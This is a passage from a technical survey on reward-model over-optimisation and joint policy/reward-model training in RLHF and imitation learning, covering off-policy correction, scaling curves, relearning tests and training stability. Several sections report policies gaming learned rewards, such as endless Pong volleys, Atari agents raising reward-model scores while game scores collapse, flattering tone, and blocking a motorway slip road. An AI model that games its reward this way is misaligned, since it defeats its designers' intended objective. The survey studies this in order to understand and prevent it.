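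The bound is a worst case, and its right side is hard to measure because $E_{\text{train}}$ requires the true reward. The bound also counts a constant offset in the scores as error, although such an offset has no effect on the policy. Its main use is to separate the two causes of a large error. Better training can reduce $E_{\text{train}}$, but $C$ depends only on the distributions of the policy's outputs and the training data.

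For language models, Tang and colleagues split $C$ into a factor for new prompts and a factor for changed responses. A KL penalty only loosely limits the second factor, because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas $C$ depends on its square. Suppose a policy raises one response's probability from one in a thousand to one in ten and lowers all the others in proportion. The KL divergence is about 0.37, and $C$ is about 3.3. If the response starts at one in a million instead, the divergence rises to about 1.1 and $C$ to 100. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that a policy can adopt a flattering tone with little increase in KL divergence, so a small divergence doesn't rule out over-optimisation.

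Covariate shift doesn't always make a reward inaccurate. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language-model judge estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and the language model Qwen3-1.7B trains on that estimate. Every question had an answer key that the judge never saw, so the reward could be checked on all 25,600 answers the policy produced in a run. The judge scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 95.6% of the time, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The policy's answers changed during the run, but they didn't shift toward ones the judge overrated. This is a favourable case because the questions had definite answers, and it provides little evidence about tasks such as creative writing.

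### More data from the same policy does not help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse the common case where all the comparisons come from the starting policy $\pi_1$. Let $L_\pi(\phi)$ be the expected Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons of responses from policy $\pi$. With more and more data from $\pi_1$, the fit approaches $\phi_1$, the weights that minimise $L_{\pi_1}$. When training reaches policy $\pi_i$, however, the updates need $\phi_i$, the weights that minimise $L_{\pi_i}$. By definition,

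$$L_{\pi_i}(\phi_1)\;\ge\;L_{\pi_i}(\phi_i).$$

If the two sides differ, even unlimited labels won't remove the difference, because the fit converges to the wrong weights. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent. The policy gradient computed from it is generally inconsistent too, so training may not reach the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and policy updates. In the example, a million labels at 0 and 1 still give a slope of +0.75, while the best line at 3 and 4 has a slope of −0.75.

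The argument depends on the reward model being misspecified, meaning that no setting of its weights reproduces the true reward. If some setting does and the data covers every response, that setting is best for every policy and the two sides are equal. This is the case for the quadratic model once it has the pooled data. Ackermann and colleagues assume that human judgment is too complex for the reward model to represent exactly. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is for a big network. They also cite a 2025 proof by Fluri and colleagues that a reward model with a small training error can still produce a policy whose true reward is far below the best possible.

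### Reweighting the old comparisons

The direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the current policy's responses. Because that is slow and expensive, Ackermann and colleagues instead give more weight to the old comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce. This standard technique is called importance weighting. For a comparison between a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the weight is

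$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r\mid x)}.$$

The human judgment cancels in the ratio because it is the same whichever policy wrote the responses. Multiplying each comparison's loss by $w$ makes the average over $\pi_1$'s data equal $L_{\pi_i}$, so with enough comparisons the fit approaches $\phi_i$.

The method works only if the old data contain at least some of the new behaviour. Suppose the first policy in the example produces 0 and 1 with probability 45% each, and 3 and 4 with probability 5% each. The best line then has a slope of +0.14. If the policy later reverses these proportions, weighting the old data by 9 at 3 and 4, and by 1/9 at 0 and 1, gives a slope of −0.14. This is the slope of the best line for the later policy, found without any new labels.

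Weighting the comparisons makes the fit noisier. When the data consists of random pairs, both sides of a comparison are at 3 or 4 only 1% of the time, but each of those comparisons gets a weight of $9\times9=81$. In a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, about 10 would carry 81% of the total weight. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight, and part of it shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. With a largest weight of 81, keeping that part as small as it would be without weighting would take about 6,600 times as many comparisons.

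They acknowledge that a correct local fit doesn't guarantee a good policy either. The reweighted line slopes down, so a policy that follows it without a constraint passes the peak at 2 and ends up at 0. Their method therefore also changes the KL penalty after each refit to measure distance from the current policy instead of the starting one. This keeps the next stage close to where the new reward model should be accurate.

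### What the correction achieved

Ackermann and colleagues first tried the method on a problem much like the straight-line example. The policy chose a point on a plane, the true reward had many peaks, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. With ordinary training, the true reward rose and then fell as the reward model became less accurate on the policy's choices. When they refit the reward model on reweighted data after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best reward in three stages.

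The language-model experiments used the scores of an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. The starting policy wrote about 278,000 pairs of responses, and the large model chose the better response in each pair. In the corrected runs, a smaller reward model was trained on these pairs, and the policy was trained against the smaller model for 100,000 samples before each refit of that model. The results below are the percentage of responses that the large model preferred to the dataset's reference responses.

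| Task | Policy | Ordinary training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The corrected runs did better in every row. On summaries, the three-stage version used as many policy samples as ordinary training, and the two-stage version used a third fewer. The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points, and the other rows come from one seed each. In another test, where the small language model GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the comparisons and judged the final summaries, the score rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

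Importance weighting probably did not cause these gains. Raw weights for whole responses vary enormously because a response's probability is a product over its tokens. The language-model experiments therefore used weights that vary less. They replaced the denominator with a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% new policy, so that no weight could exceed 10, and then raised the result to the power 0.001. This makes the largest possible weight 1.002. A comparison that had become a million times less likely would still have a weight of 0.986, so the refit treated all the comparisons almost equally.

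A single-seed test with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model suggests another cause. Ordinary training scored 59.6%, moving only the KL reference while keeping the original reward model scored 67.5%, and the full three-stage method scored 71.7%. Moving the reference therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain. Weakening the penalty doesn't fully explain the gain, because ordinary training with the best penalty strength still did worse than the full method.

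The remaining 4 points may come from refitting itself. A freshly trained network might not share the errors that the policy had learned to exploit, even if it trained on the same comparisons. Variation between seeds could also explain part of the difference. The experiments lack a control refit with every weight set to 1. The theory and the four-unit experiment support importance weighting, but the language-model results mainly support moving the reference and perhaps replacing the reward model.

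### Errors that remove their own evidence

When the designers do collect new comparisons from the current policy, the reward model's earlier mistakes influence which comparisons they get. Casper and colleagues discuss this as a case of auto-induced distributional shift, a term from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. For example, a crash predictor changes its own data if it warns drivers and they avoid crashes. If a predictor trained in summer meets snowy roads in winter, the shift is an ordinary one, because the snow would have fallen anyway. Krueger and colleagues stress that auto-induced shifts aren't bad in themselves. Preventing crashes is desirable, and in reinforcement learning a policy is supposed to change which states it visits.

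Casper and colleagues warn that in joint training, the shift in the data can hide the reward model's errors. The policy produces features that the reward model overrates more often, so they gradually fill the feedback data, and it drops features that the reward model underrates, so they disappear from the data. Once the policy no longer produces varied alternatives, new feedback can't easily correct either error.

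A comparison shows how much people value a feature only when one response has it and the other doesn't. Suppose people don't care about bullet points, but the reward model adds 1 point for them. If both responses use bullet points, the bonus cancels out of the score gap, so training on that comparison doesn't change the bonus.

Suppose half of the responses use bullet points at first, and the reward model overrates bullet points by one point. With a KL coefficient of 0.5, their share rises to 88%, as in the previous section's two-response example. If the KL reference moves to the latest policy after every round and the error persists, the share rises to 98.2% in the second round and 99.8% in the third. Out of 1,000 random pairs, the number with bullet points on only one side falls from 500 to 210, then 35, then 5. New comparisons could still easily correct the error after one round, but after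 three, almost no pairs would be left that could reveal it. The number of useful pairs falls in the same way for a feature that the reward model underrates by one point, as its share drops from 50% to 12%, then 1.8%, then 0.2%.

Old comparisons help here because the 500 useful pairs from the first round are still valid, unless those comparisons caused the mistake, for example because the first raters had an unusual liking for bullet points.

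The same is true of the straight-line example. If the policy at 4 still sometimes produces 3, people will prefer 3, and a refit will reverse the slope. If it produces only 4, every comparison is between 4 and 4. The line predicts a tie whatever its slope, so these comparisons give no basis for changing the slope.

Policies tend to lose variety during reinforcement learning. Casper and colleagues cite several studies that found this in language models. They note that losing variety can be useful, since an assistant that is 90% sure should say "probably" every time rather than "no" in one answer out of ten. In Ackermann and colleagues' chat experiment, the number of distinct meanings among 20 answers to a prompt was 11.9 with ordinary training and 11.3 after three corrected stages. The difference is small, but it is in the direction one would expect when the KL reference keeps moving.

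The policy can change the reward model's data whether or not the reward model benefits. Krueger and colleagues tested when a learner exploits its influence over its own data. Their model guessed two random quantities, and a high guess for one made the other easier to predict on the next step. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent alone didn't exploit this effect, but models could learn to when an outer procedure repeatedly replaced the worst-performing fifth of a population with copies of the best. By analogy, a team that trained the policy and reward model together in several runs, then chose among the runs by the reward model's accuracy on fresh comparisons, might favour runs whose policies had stopped producing difficult comparisons.

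### New responses without new judgments

Some recent methods update the reward model on the current policy's responses without asking anyone to judge them. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed the policy's internal activations to the reward model and update its final layers at every step. Each training pair consists of the two responses to a prompt that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest.

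This method keeps the inputs current, but the labels come from the model that needs correcting. In the straight-line example, a reward model with a positive slope would label 4 as better than 3, and training on that label would make the slope steeper. Huang and colleagues still report that the method raised win rates by 5.2% to 8.0% on a standard chat benchmark and by 6.3% on summaries. The policy's activations may supply information the original reward model lacked.

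They also found that late in training, the responses to a prompt became more alike and received nearly identical scores. To counter this, they added a loss term that spreads out the scores within each prompt's group of responses. This term can restore a signal for the policy, but it can't show which response people would prefer.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also trains the reward model on pairs that the model itself has labelled, after filtering out responses with ambiguous scores. The filter should remove many random mistakes, but not a confident, systematic one such as the bonus for bullet points. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar shift in a language model that learns to write critiques. The network that scores these critiques may become miscalibrated on later ones, so each iteration first updates the network on one part of the dataset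 and then uses it to score the rest.

Another way to label new responses without people is to treat the policy's most common answer as the better one. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method of this kind, using their own implementation because they found no public code. It samples ten responses to a prompt and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group has at least four members, it takes the preferred response from that group and the rejected one from another. Training on these labels favors the answers the policy already gives most often, so it could speed up the loss of variety. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the method scored 57.1% on summaries, against 62.9% for ordinary training, although its results varied by almost 10 points between seeds.

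## What does the policy do once the reward model is no longer updated?

A policy that keeps training after its reward model stops being updated may start to behave in ways that the reward model has no data on. Christiano and colleagues tested an extreme case in 2017 by collecting every comparison at the start of training.

In the normal loop, a policy with random weights supplied the clips for only a quarter of the robotics comparisons and a smaller share of the Atari comparisons. In the modified runs, all 700 robotics comparisons and about 5,000 Atari comparisons came from the beginning of training. The results are averages over five runs of each robotics task and three of each game. A program labelled the clips and always preferred the one with the higher true reward, so the labels contained no human error.

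The modified runs did poorly. The clearest example was Pong, in which a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. Christiano and colleagues explain that the policy's state distribution changes during training, so a reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward.

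A paddle that moves at random probably misses most balls, so the early clips would contain many lost points but very few scored ones. A reward model could learn from them that losing a point is bad but have almost no evidence that scoring is good. A policy trained on this model would get as much reward from an endless volley as from winning.

### The true reward rises, then falls

Language-model training usually starts from a competent policy, so the first comparisons cover more useful behaviour than comparisons of random Pong play do. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how long such a policy, taken from the GPT-3 series, keeps improving when trained against a frozen reward model. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges and supplied the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the response with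 the higher score was always marked as the better one. Gao and colleagues fitted smaller reward models to up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then used PPO to train policies against the smaller models, in most runs without a KL penalty.

They measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. If the true reward is zero at the start, it follows

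$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each curve. The formula probably fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. Setting the derivative, $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, to zero gives the turning point:

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta d^*.$$

With invented values of $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, the true reward peaks at $d=4.5$ (a KL divergence of 20), with a gain of 0.90. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.16 moves the peak to $d=8.4$ (a KL divergence of 70) and raises the gain to 1.34.

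The formula also implies that every curve has the same shape. Substituting $d=x\,d^*$ gives $R=R(d^*)\,x(1-\log x)$. At half the peak distance, the policy has 85% of the largest possible gain. At twice the peak distance it has 61%, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance it has none. In these runs the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Training the policy for half the ideal time should therefore lose less of the gain than training it for twice the ideal time.

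Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

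Random error in the reward model can't easily explain why the true reward falls. Suppose the reward model's score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward grows more slowly than the score but never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to covariate shift, as when a reward model keeps rewarding longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

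### Longer fits and KL penalties

Gao and colleagues also found that training the reward model for four epochs instead of one made no difference to the policy's true reward, whereas one epoch on four times as much data raised it substantially. This agrees with the RewardBench 2 runs, in which the number of epochs hardly affected the policies. However, the labels contained no random errors, so there were no lucky wins like the one that skewed the fully fitted model in the three-arm example. Repeated passes over noisy human labels could do more harm.

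When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the true reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of true reward against distance, which they compare to early stopping. A briefly fitted reward model with uniformly smaller gaps between scores acts like a stronger penalty, so it might also stop the policy earlier on the curve without raising the peak. This inference depends on Gao and colleagues' result, which they warn could be sensitive to their training settings. In his textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, however, Lambert says that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence.

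### Later work on the curves

Some later methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to their results, with GPT-4 as the judge. These policies over-optimised too, so a fixed set of comparisons seems to be enough to cause the problem. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. A quadratic that starts at zero returns to zero at twice the peak distance, while the formula does so at 2.7 times. The evidence that performance rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for how fast it falls.

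The effect of the amount of data is also less clear than the effect of the reward model's size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments did not produce an explicit law for the number of comparisons. A team therefore can't use the curves to calculate how many more labels would move the peak by a given amount.

The 2022 curves also depend on a reward model as the source of truth. Lambert describes an experiment from the same year in which Bai and colleagues used preference data instead. They split the data in half and fitted one reward model to each half. They then trained the policy on one model and used the other only to check its progress. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements in the first model's score no longer carried over to the second's. The true reward may have stopped improving even earlier, because two reward models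 fitted to similar data can share errors that this check would miss.

### Can the frozen reward model train a new policy?

A joint training run produces a reward model as well as a policy. If the reward model has learned the task, it should be able to train a new policy from scratch, perhaps faster, since the new policy would have a good reward from its first step. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested this on nine games.

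In the original runs, the agents first imitated human demonstrations and then trained jointly with a reward model on 6,800 comparisons, which a program labelled using the game's score. For each game, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run, froze it and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. The frozen model did not lead to significantly better results than joint training in any game, and the results were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As the new agents trained on these three games, the reward from the frozen model rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

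The agents had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly. During joint training, the game score also dropped at times while the reward model's score rose, especially when the labels were noisy. These drops were temporary because new comparisons could correct the reward model once the behaviour became common. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model received no new feedback.

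A poor fit to the data doesn't seem to have been the cause. In Montezuma's Revenge, a reward model fitted to the program's labels tracked the true reward well on the original agent's behaviour. The fits also used several measures against overfitting, such as input noise and a penalty that adapted during training. The software kept every comparison, so the reward model hadn't lost its early data. The three games were the ones Ibarz and colleagues had chosen because they are hard to explore. Perhaps the original agents, guided by demonstrations, had avoided many of the mistakes that a new agent could make.

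This experiment used only one reward model per game, so it can't show how often such failures occur. The agents also learned with a form of deep Q-learning rather than a policy-gradient method. Deep Q-learning estimates the value of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate.

### Training the original policy for longer

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) studied what makes relearning fail. The experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Joint training had 50 rounds. In each, the original agent trained, a program labelled about 40 new comparisons, and the reward model trained for five epochs.

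McKinney and colleagues varied only the original agent's total training, from 1 million to 8 million steps. The agent therefore took between 20,000 and 160,000 steps per round, but the number of comparisons was always 2,000. They ran joint training ten times for each training length. After each run, they froze the reward model and trained five new agents on it, for a total of 50 new agents per training length.

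The original agents earned more true reward with a larger budget, but the new agents earned less. If McKinney and colleagues had judged the reward models only by the original agents, which trained alongside them, they would have ranked the budgets in the wrong order for relearning.

They suggest that the reward model from the longer run overfits to good behaviour and gives poor guidance to a new agent, which starts out moving at random. In an example dataset of comparisons from an 8-million-step run, most clips showed the robot already doing well, while a dataset from a 1-million-step run covered poor, middling and good behaviour more evenly.

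To see how the budget could have this effect, suppose the original agent needs 400,000 steps to learn to run, and each round's comparisons cover only its recent behaviour. With the smallest budget, the agent learns to run over 20 rounds, which produce 800 comparisons. With the largest budget, it learns in two and a half rounds, which produce about 100. The other 1,900 comparisons are between examples of behaviour from an agent that already runs well. They can teach the reward model which of two fast gaits is better, but not how a robot on its back should begin to get up.

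The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. One way to test it would be to add comparisons of poor behaviour to the dataset from a long run, refit the reward model and see whether new agents do better. The reward model was trained the same way at every budget, so the results don't show the effect of fitting it for more or fewer epochs.

The effect may also depend on the task, since it did not appear in a gridworld where agents move between the squares of a 10-by-10 grid. The new agents did slightly better than the original ones, and a larger budget did not significantly harm them. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a simple setting, the original agent either finds the best policy for the current reward in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely, which would leave little room for a gradual decline. Even so, the learned reward moved further from the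 true one after about 400,000 steps, by a measure that ignores differences that don't affect the best policy.

The HalfCheetah agents used soft actor-critic, which trains the policy on a store of past experience. After each round, the software recalculated the rewards in that store with the latest reward model. PPO and TRPO train mainly on the current policy's behaviour, so the effect of stopping reward model updates could be larger or smaller with them.

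### Averaging several reward models

In another gridworld, McKinney and colleagues found that averaging five reward models prevented relearning failures. A wall with a narrow gap divided the grid into an inside and an outside half, and the agent earned reward for staying inside. The original agents mostly stayed there, so there was little data on the outside half. Single reward models sometimes wrongly gave outside squares a high reward.

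With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. With the average of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents' performance hardly changed, so again it did not reveal the problem.

Averaging several reward networks helps because the policy moves toward the highest predicted reward anywhere on the grid. Suppose the outside half has 200 squares with a true reward of 0, and a single network's errors there are independent with a standard deviation of 5. The largest error will typically be about 14, more than the reward of 10 on the best inside square. Averaging five networks with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 2.2 and the largest error to about 6, so the inside squares keep the highest reward.

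Averaging can't correct errors that all the networks share. Christiano and colleagues normally averaged three networks, yet training on early comparisons alone still led to endless volleys in Pong. If scored points are missing from the data, all three networks lack that information. Ibarz and colleagues had stopped using ensembles to choose clips because ensembles did no better than random choice and slowed the reward model's updates, so their results don't show whether averaging would have protected their Atari agents.

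### Retraining on repaired rewards

More recently, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used preferences to correct flawed rewards that people had written by hand. One such formula rewards a high average speed on a motorway, and a policy trained on it learns to block the slip road so that other cars can't join. Their method trains a network to predict a correction, which it adds to the original reward.

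In each round, the method compares the behaviour of a policy trained on the current reward with that of a fixed reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. It then refits the correction to all the comparisons so far. The loss discourages changes where the original formula already agrees with the preferences. Where they disagree, it favours lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising it for the better one.

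To test whether the repaired rewards could be reused, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on them with PPO, using three random seeds. The tasks were controlling traffic, setting pandemic lockdown rules and choosing insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes. In all three, the new policies came close to the best achievable true reward. When training continued for more steps than the repair had used, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task.

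These rewards may have worked better in retraining than the HalfCheetah ones because a formula supplied much of the reward, even for behaviour missing from the comparisons. It may also have helped that each new set of comparisons included the reference policy's behaviour as well as the latest policy's. The experiments don't isolate either cause, and the tasks were also different.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is a sensible precaution when the algorithm and network are unchanged. It may not be enough with a more powerful algorithm, which might reach the same unfamiliar behaviour in fewer steps.

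### What a good policy shows about its reward model

When joint training produces a good policy, the successive versions of the reward model must have scored that policy's behavior well enough for it to improve. The final version may never have been used to train a policy that was just starting out. In the 2017 Atari runs, for instance, the reward model kept only the latest labels, so by the end its training data no longer included the comparisons of random play that had shaped the policy's rewards at the start.

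If the reward model is a discriminator and the policy matches the expert perfectly, the discriminator would output 0.5 for everything the expert does, and the data would no longer determine the reward for any other behaviour. A new policy would then have nothing to learn from. Real discriminators are imperfect and may keep some useful information from earlier rounds. McKinney and colleagues also cite a 2020 method by Ni and colleagues that learns a reward from demonstrations, and new policies trained on that reward did match the expert.

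A team that wants only the policy, and will use it only in the environment where it trained, can discard the reward model, as McKinney and colleagues point out. The reward model's quality matters if a team wants to train a different network on it, use a stronger algorithm or continue training the same policy for longer.

Relearning is a stricter test than looking at the original policy, but passing it doesn't prove that the reward is correct. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) fitted a reward model directly to the true reward in a gridworld where an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square. By changing the model's input images, they found that it had learned a different rule, which gave a reward of about 1 when no goal was visible and about 0 when one was. The two rules agreed in the training environment because the agent covers the goal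 when it reaches it.

When Michaud and colleagues added a second goal, the reward model's scores were wrong. It gave about 0 for reaching a goal, because the other goal was still visible, and slightly less than 0 the rest of the time. Reaching a goal still had the highest score, so new policies trained on this reward with PPO did almost exactly as well as those trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues then describe a hypothetical environment with an object that removes all the goals. The reward model would lead the agent straight to that object, and the agent would earn no true reward.

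## Is policy-gradient training stable when the reward keeps moving?

Updating the reward model can correct its errors, but each update also changes the objective the policy is optimising. Training stability depends on how much the reward changes, how fast it changes compared with the policy, and whether the policy's progress causes those changes.

### What one change can do

Suppose an update changes the reward for every state-action pair by at most $\varepsilon$. If the policy stays the same, its discounted return changes by at most

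$$|J'-J|\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\varepsilon\;=\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The same limit applies to the value of any action. The policy gradient multiplies these values by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ and by another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. If $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ always has length at most $G$, the policy gradient changes by at most $G\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

With $\gamma=0.99$, the return can change by at most $100\varepsilon$ and the gradient by at most $10{,}000\,G\varepsilon$. An update that moves rewards by only 0.01 could therefore change the return by up to 1 and the gradient by up to $100\,G$.

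These are worst cases, and no single change in the reward can reach both. The gradient is linear in the reward, so the change in the gradient equals the gradient computed from the change in reward alone. If an update adds 0.01 to every reward, the return rises by the full 1, but the expected gradient stays the same because every action's value rises by the same amount.

The gradient limit also ignores that the effects of successive actions partly cancel. At each step, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's actions, so the sum of $t$ such terms has an average length of at most $G\sqrt{t}$, not $Gt$. This lowers the limit to $G\varepsilon\sum_t\gamma^t\sqrt{t+1}$, which is about $890\,G\varepsilon$. The lower limit still counts reward changes in states that the policy never visits. If a language model gets one reward per response, there is no long sum, and its expected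 reward changes by at most $\varepsilon$.

### Many changes in a row

To judge a whole run, theorists use dynamic regret. At each step, they compare the policy's reward with what the best policy for that step's reward function would earn, and they add up the shortfalls. Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*, prove a limit on this regret for a policy-gradient method. If the environment itself stays the same, the limit depends on the total change in the reward,

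$$\Delta_T=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}\big|r_{t+1}(s,a)-r_t(s,a)\big|.$$

After $T$ steps in an environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{|S||A|}\;\Delta_T^{1/6}\,T^{5/6}$, ignoring logarithms. The bound on average regret per step is therefore proportional to $(\Delta_T/T)^{1/6}$, so the reward must change 64 times more slowly to halve it. If the reward keeps changing at a constant rate, this bound never shrinks. If the reward model settles and $\Delta_T$ stops growing, the bound falls slowly to zero.

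Mao and colleagues showed earlier that no algorithm can guarantee better than $(\Delta_T/T)^{1/3}$, a limit that halves when the reward moves 8 times more slowly. Jali and colleagues suspect that the gap between this limit and their own guarantee comes from their proof, not the method.

The method periodically resets the policy to choosing actions at random and its value estimates to zero, because an action that the policy has abandoned may later become the best one. If the reward changes by a millionth per step on average, the recommended settings in theory, ignoring constant factors, are a restart about every 100,000 steps and learning rates of 0.01 for the value estimates and 0.001 for the policy. If the reward changes by a thousandth per step, they are a restart about every 320 steps and learning rates of 0.1 and 0.03. This reset is impractical for a pretrained language model because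 it would erase everything the model had learned.

Low regret shows only that the policy keeps up with the learned reward. In the straight-line example, a policy that jumped to the new highest-scoring point after every refit would have no regret, although its true reward would be 0 at both ends.

### One fast learner and one slow one

In the settings above, the policy learns more slowly than its value estimates. This is a two-timescale method, in which one learner changes slowly enough for the other to track it.

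Suppose a target moves by $v$ at each step, and an estimate closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap. The gap settles at $v/\alpha$, where the two movements balance. If the target moves by 0.001, the estimate stays about 0.01 behind when it closes a tenth of the gap at each step, and 0.1 behind when it closes a hundredth. As the slow learner's speed relative to the fast one's approaches zero, the lag vanishes, and the pair behaves as if the fast learner always had the right answer. This requires the fast learner's problem to have a single answer that changes smoothly as the slow learner moves. Newer proofs allow the policy and the value estimate to learn at similar speeds.

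Training with a learned reward involves three learners: the reward model, the value network and the policy. Qian, Weng and Tan (2023), in *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the reward model's learning rate at least as high as the value network's, which was at least as high as the policy's. With the learning rates ordered this way, the reward model stays close to its best fit for the policy's current behaviour.

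A strict cap on the reward model's steps makes it more likely that the policy will nearly optimise each version of the reward before the next one arrives. This can be stable in theory, but it gives the policy more time to exploit the errors in each version, so the policy can track a slowly changing reward easily and still learn the wrong behaviour.

### When the two learners pull in opposite directions

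In adversarial imitation, the reward model's objective is the opposite of the policy's, and this can produce cycles. Suppose a policy learns to drive by imitating an expert. Let $x$ be how much faster the policy drives than the expert, and let the reward be $w$ times the speed. The policy tries to increase $wx$, and the reward model tries to decrease it in order to score the expert above the policy. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the updates are

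$$x\leftarrow x+0.1\,w,\qquad w\leftarrow w-0.1\,x.$$

The solution is $x=w=0$, where the policy matches the expert. Suppose the policy starts 1 unit too slow, with $w=0$. The reward model begins to reward speed, and after 16 steps the policy has almost exactly the expert's speed. But $w$ has reached 1.08 by then, so the policy keeps getting faster. After 32 steps it is 1.17 units too fast, and the reward model is only beginning to penalise speed.

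Each pair of updates multiplies $x^2+w^2$ by $1+0.1^2=1.01$. After 100 steps, $(x,w)$ is $1.01^{50}=1.64$ times further from the solution than when it started, and it keeps spiralling outwards.

Slowing the reward model doesn't solve the problem. Even with steps a quarter of the size, which is similar to capping its training, the swings still grow by about 13% over 100 steps. If the policy and reward model update alternately rather than simultaneously, they circle the solution without getting closer on average. Penalizing the reward's weight does work. Subtracting $0.25\,w^2$ from the reward model's objective brings the pair to about an eighth of its starting distance from the solution in 100 steps. The discriminator restraints described earlier may help partly because they have a similar effect.

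Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove convergence for a more realistic version of this game, with the alternating small-batch updates that practitioners use. The usual proofs require an objective that is convex for one player and concave for the other, which adversarial imitation lacks. Other methods avoid this requirement by solving the reward model's problem almost exactly before each policy update, but this takes too much computation in practice.

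Training provably approaches a stationary point if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and certain other conditions hold. At a stationary point, neither the policy's gradient nor the reward model's points to an improvement, but the policy may not match the expert. The other conditions matter, because the reward in the driving example also has this form, with a single feature, and alternating updates there circle forever. A separate theorem addresses how well imitation of the recorded demonstrations generalizes to the expert's overall behaviour. Its guarantee is weaker when the reward model can represent a richer set of functions.

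*When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (2020) addresses the harder question of when training reaches the best solution, not just a stationary point. The proof must account for the correlation between neighbouring states in an expert's trajectory, which makes a batch of them less informative than the same number of independent samples.

### Why preference learning need not spiral

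A reward model fitted to preferences is trained to predict people's choices, not to lower the policy's score. Suppose those choices reflect a true weight $w^*$ for speed, and the reward model can represent it. The best fit is then $w^*$ however fast the policy drives. A simplified update would be $w\leftarrow w+0.1(w^*-w)$, which doesn't contain $x$. The error shrinks by a tenth at each step, so the weight's total movement never exceeds its initial error, however long training lasts. $\Delta_T$ therefore levels off, and the regret limit is most useful in this case.

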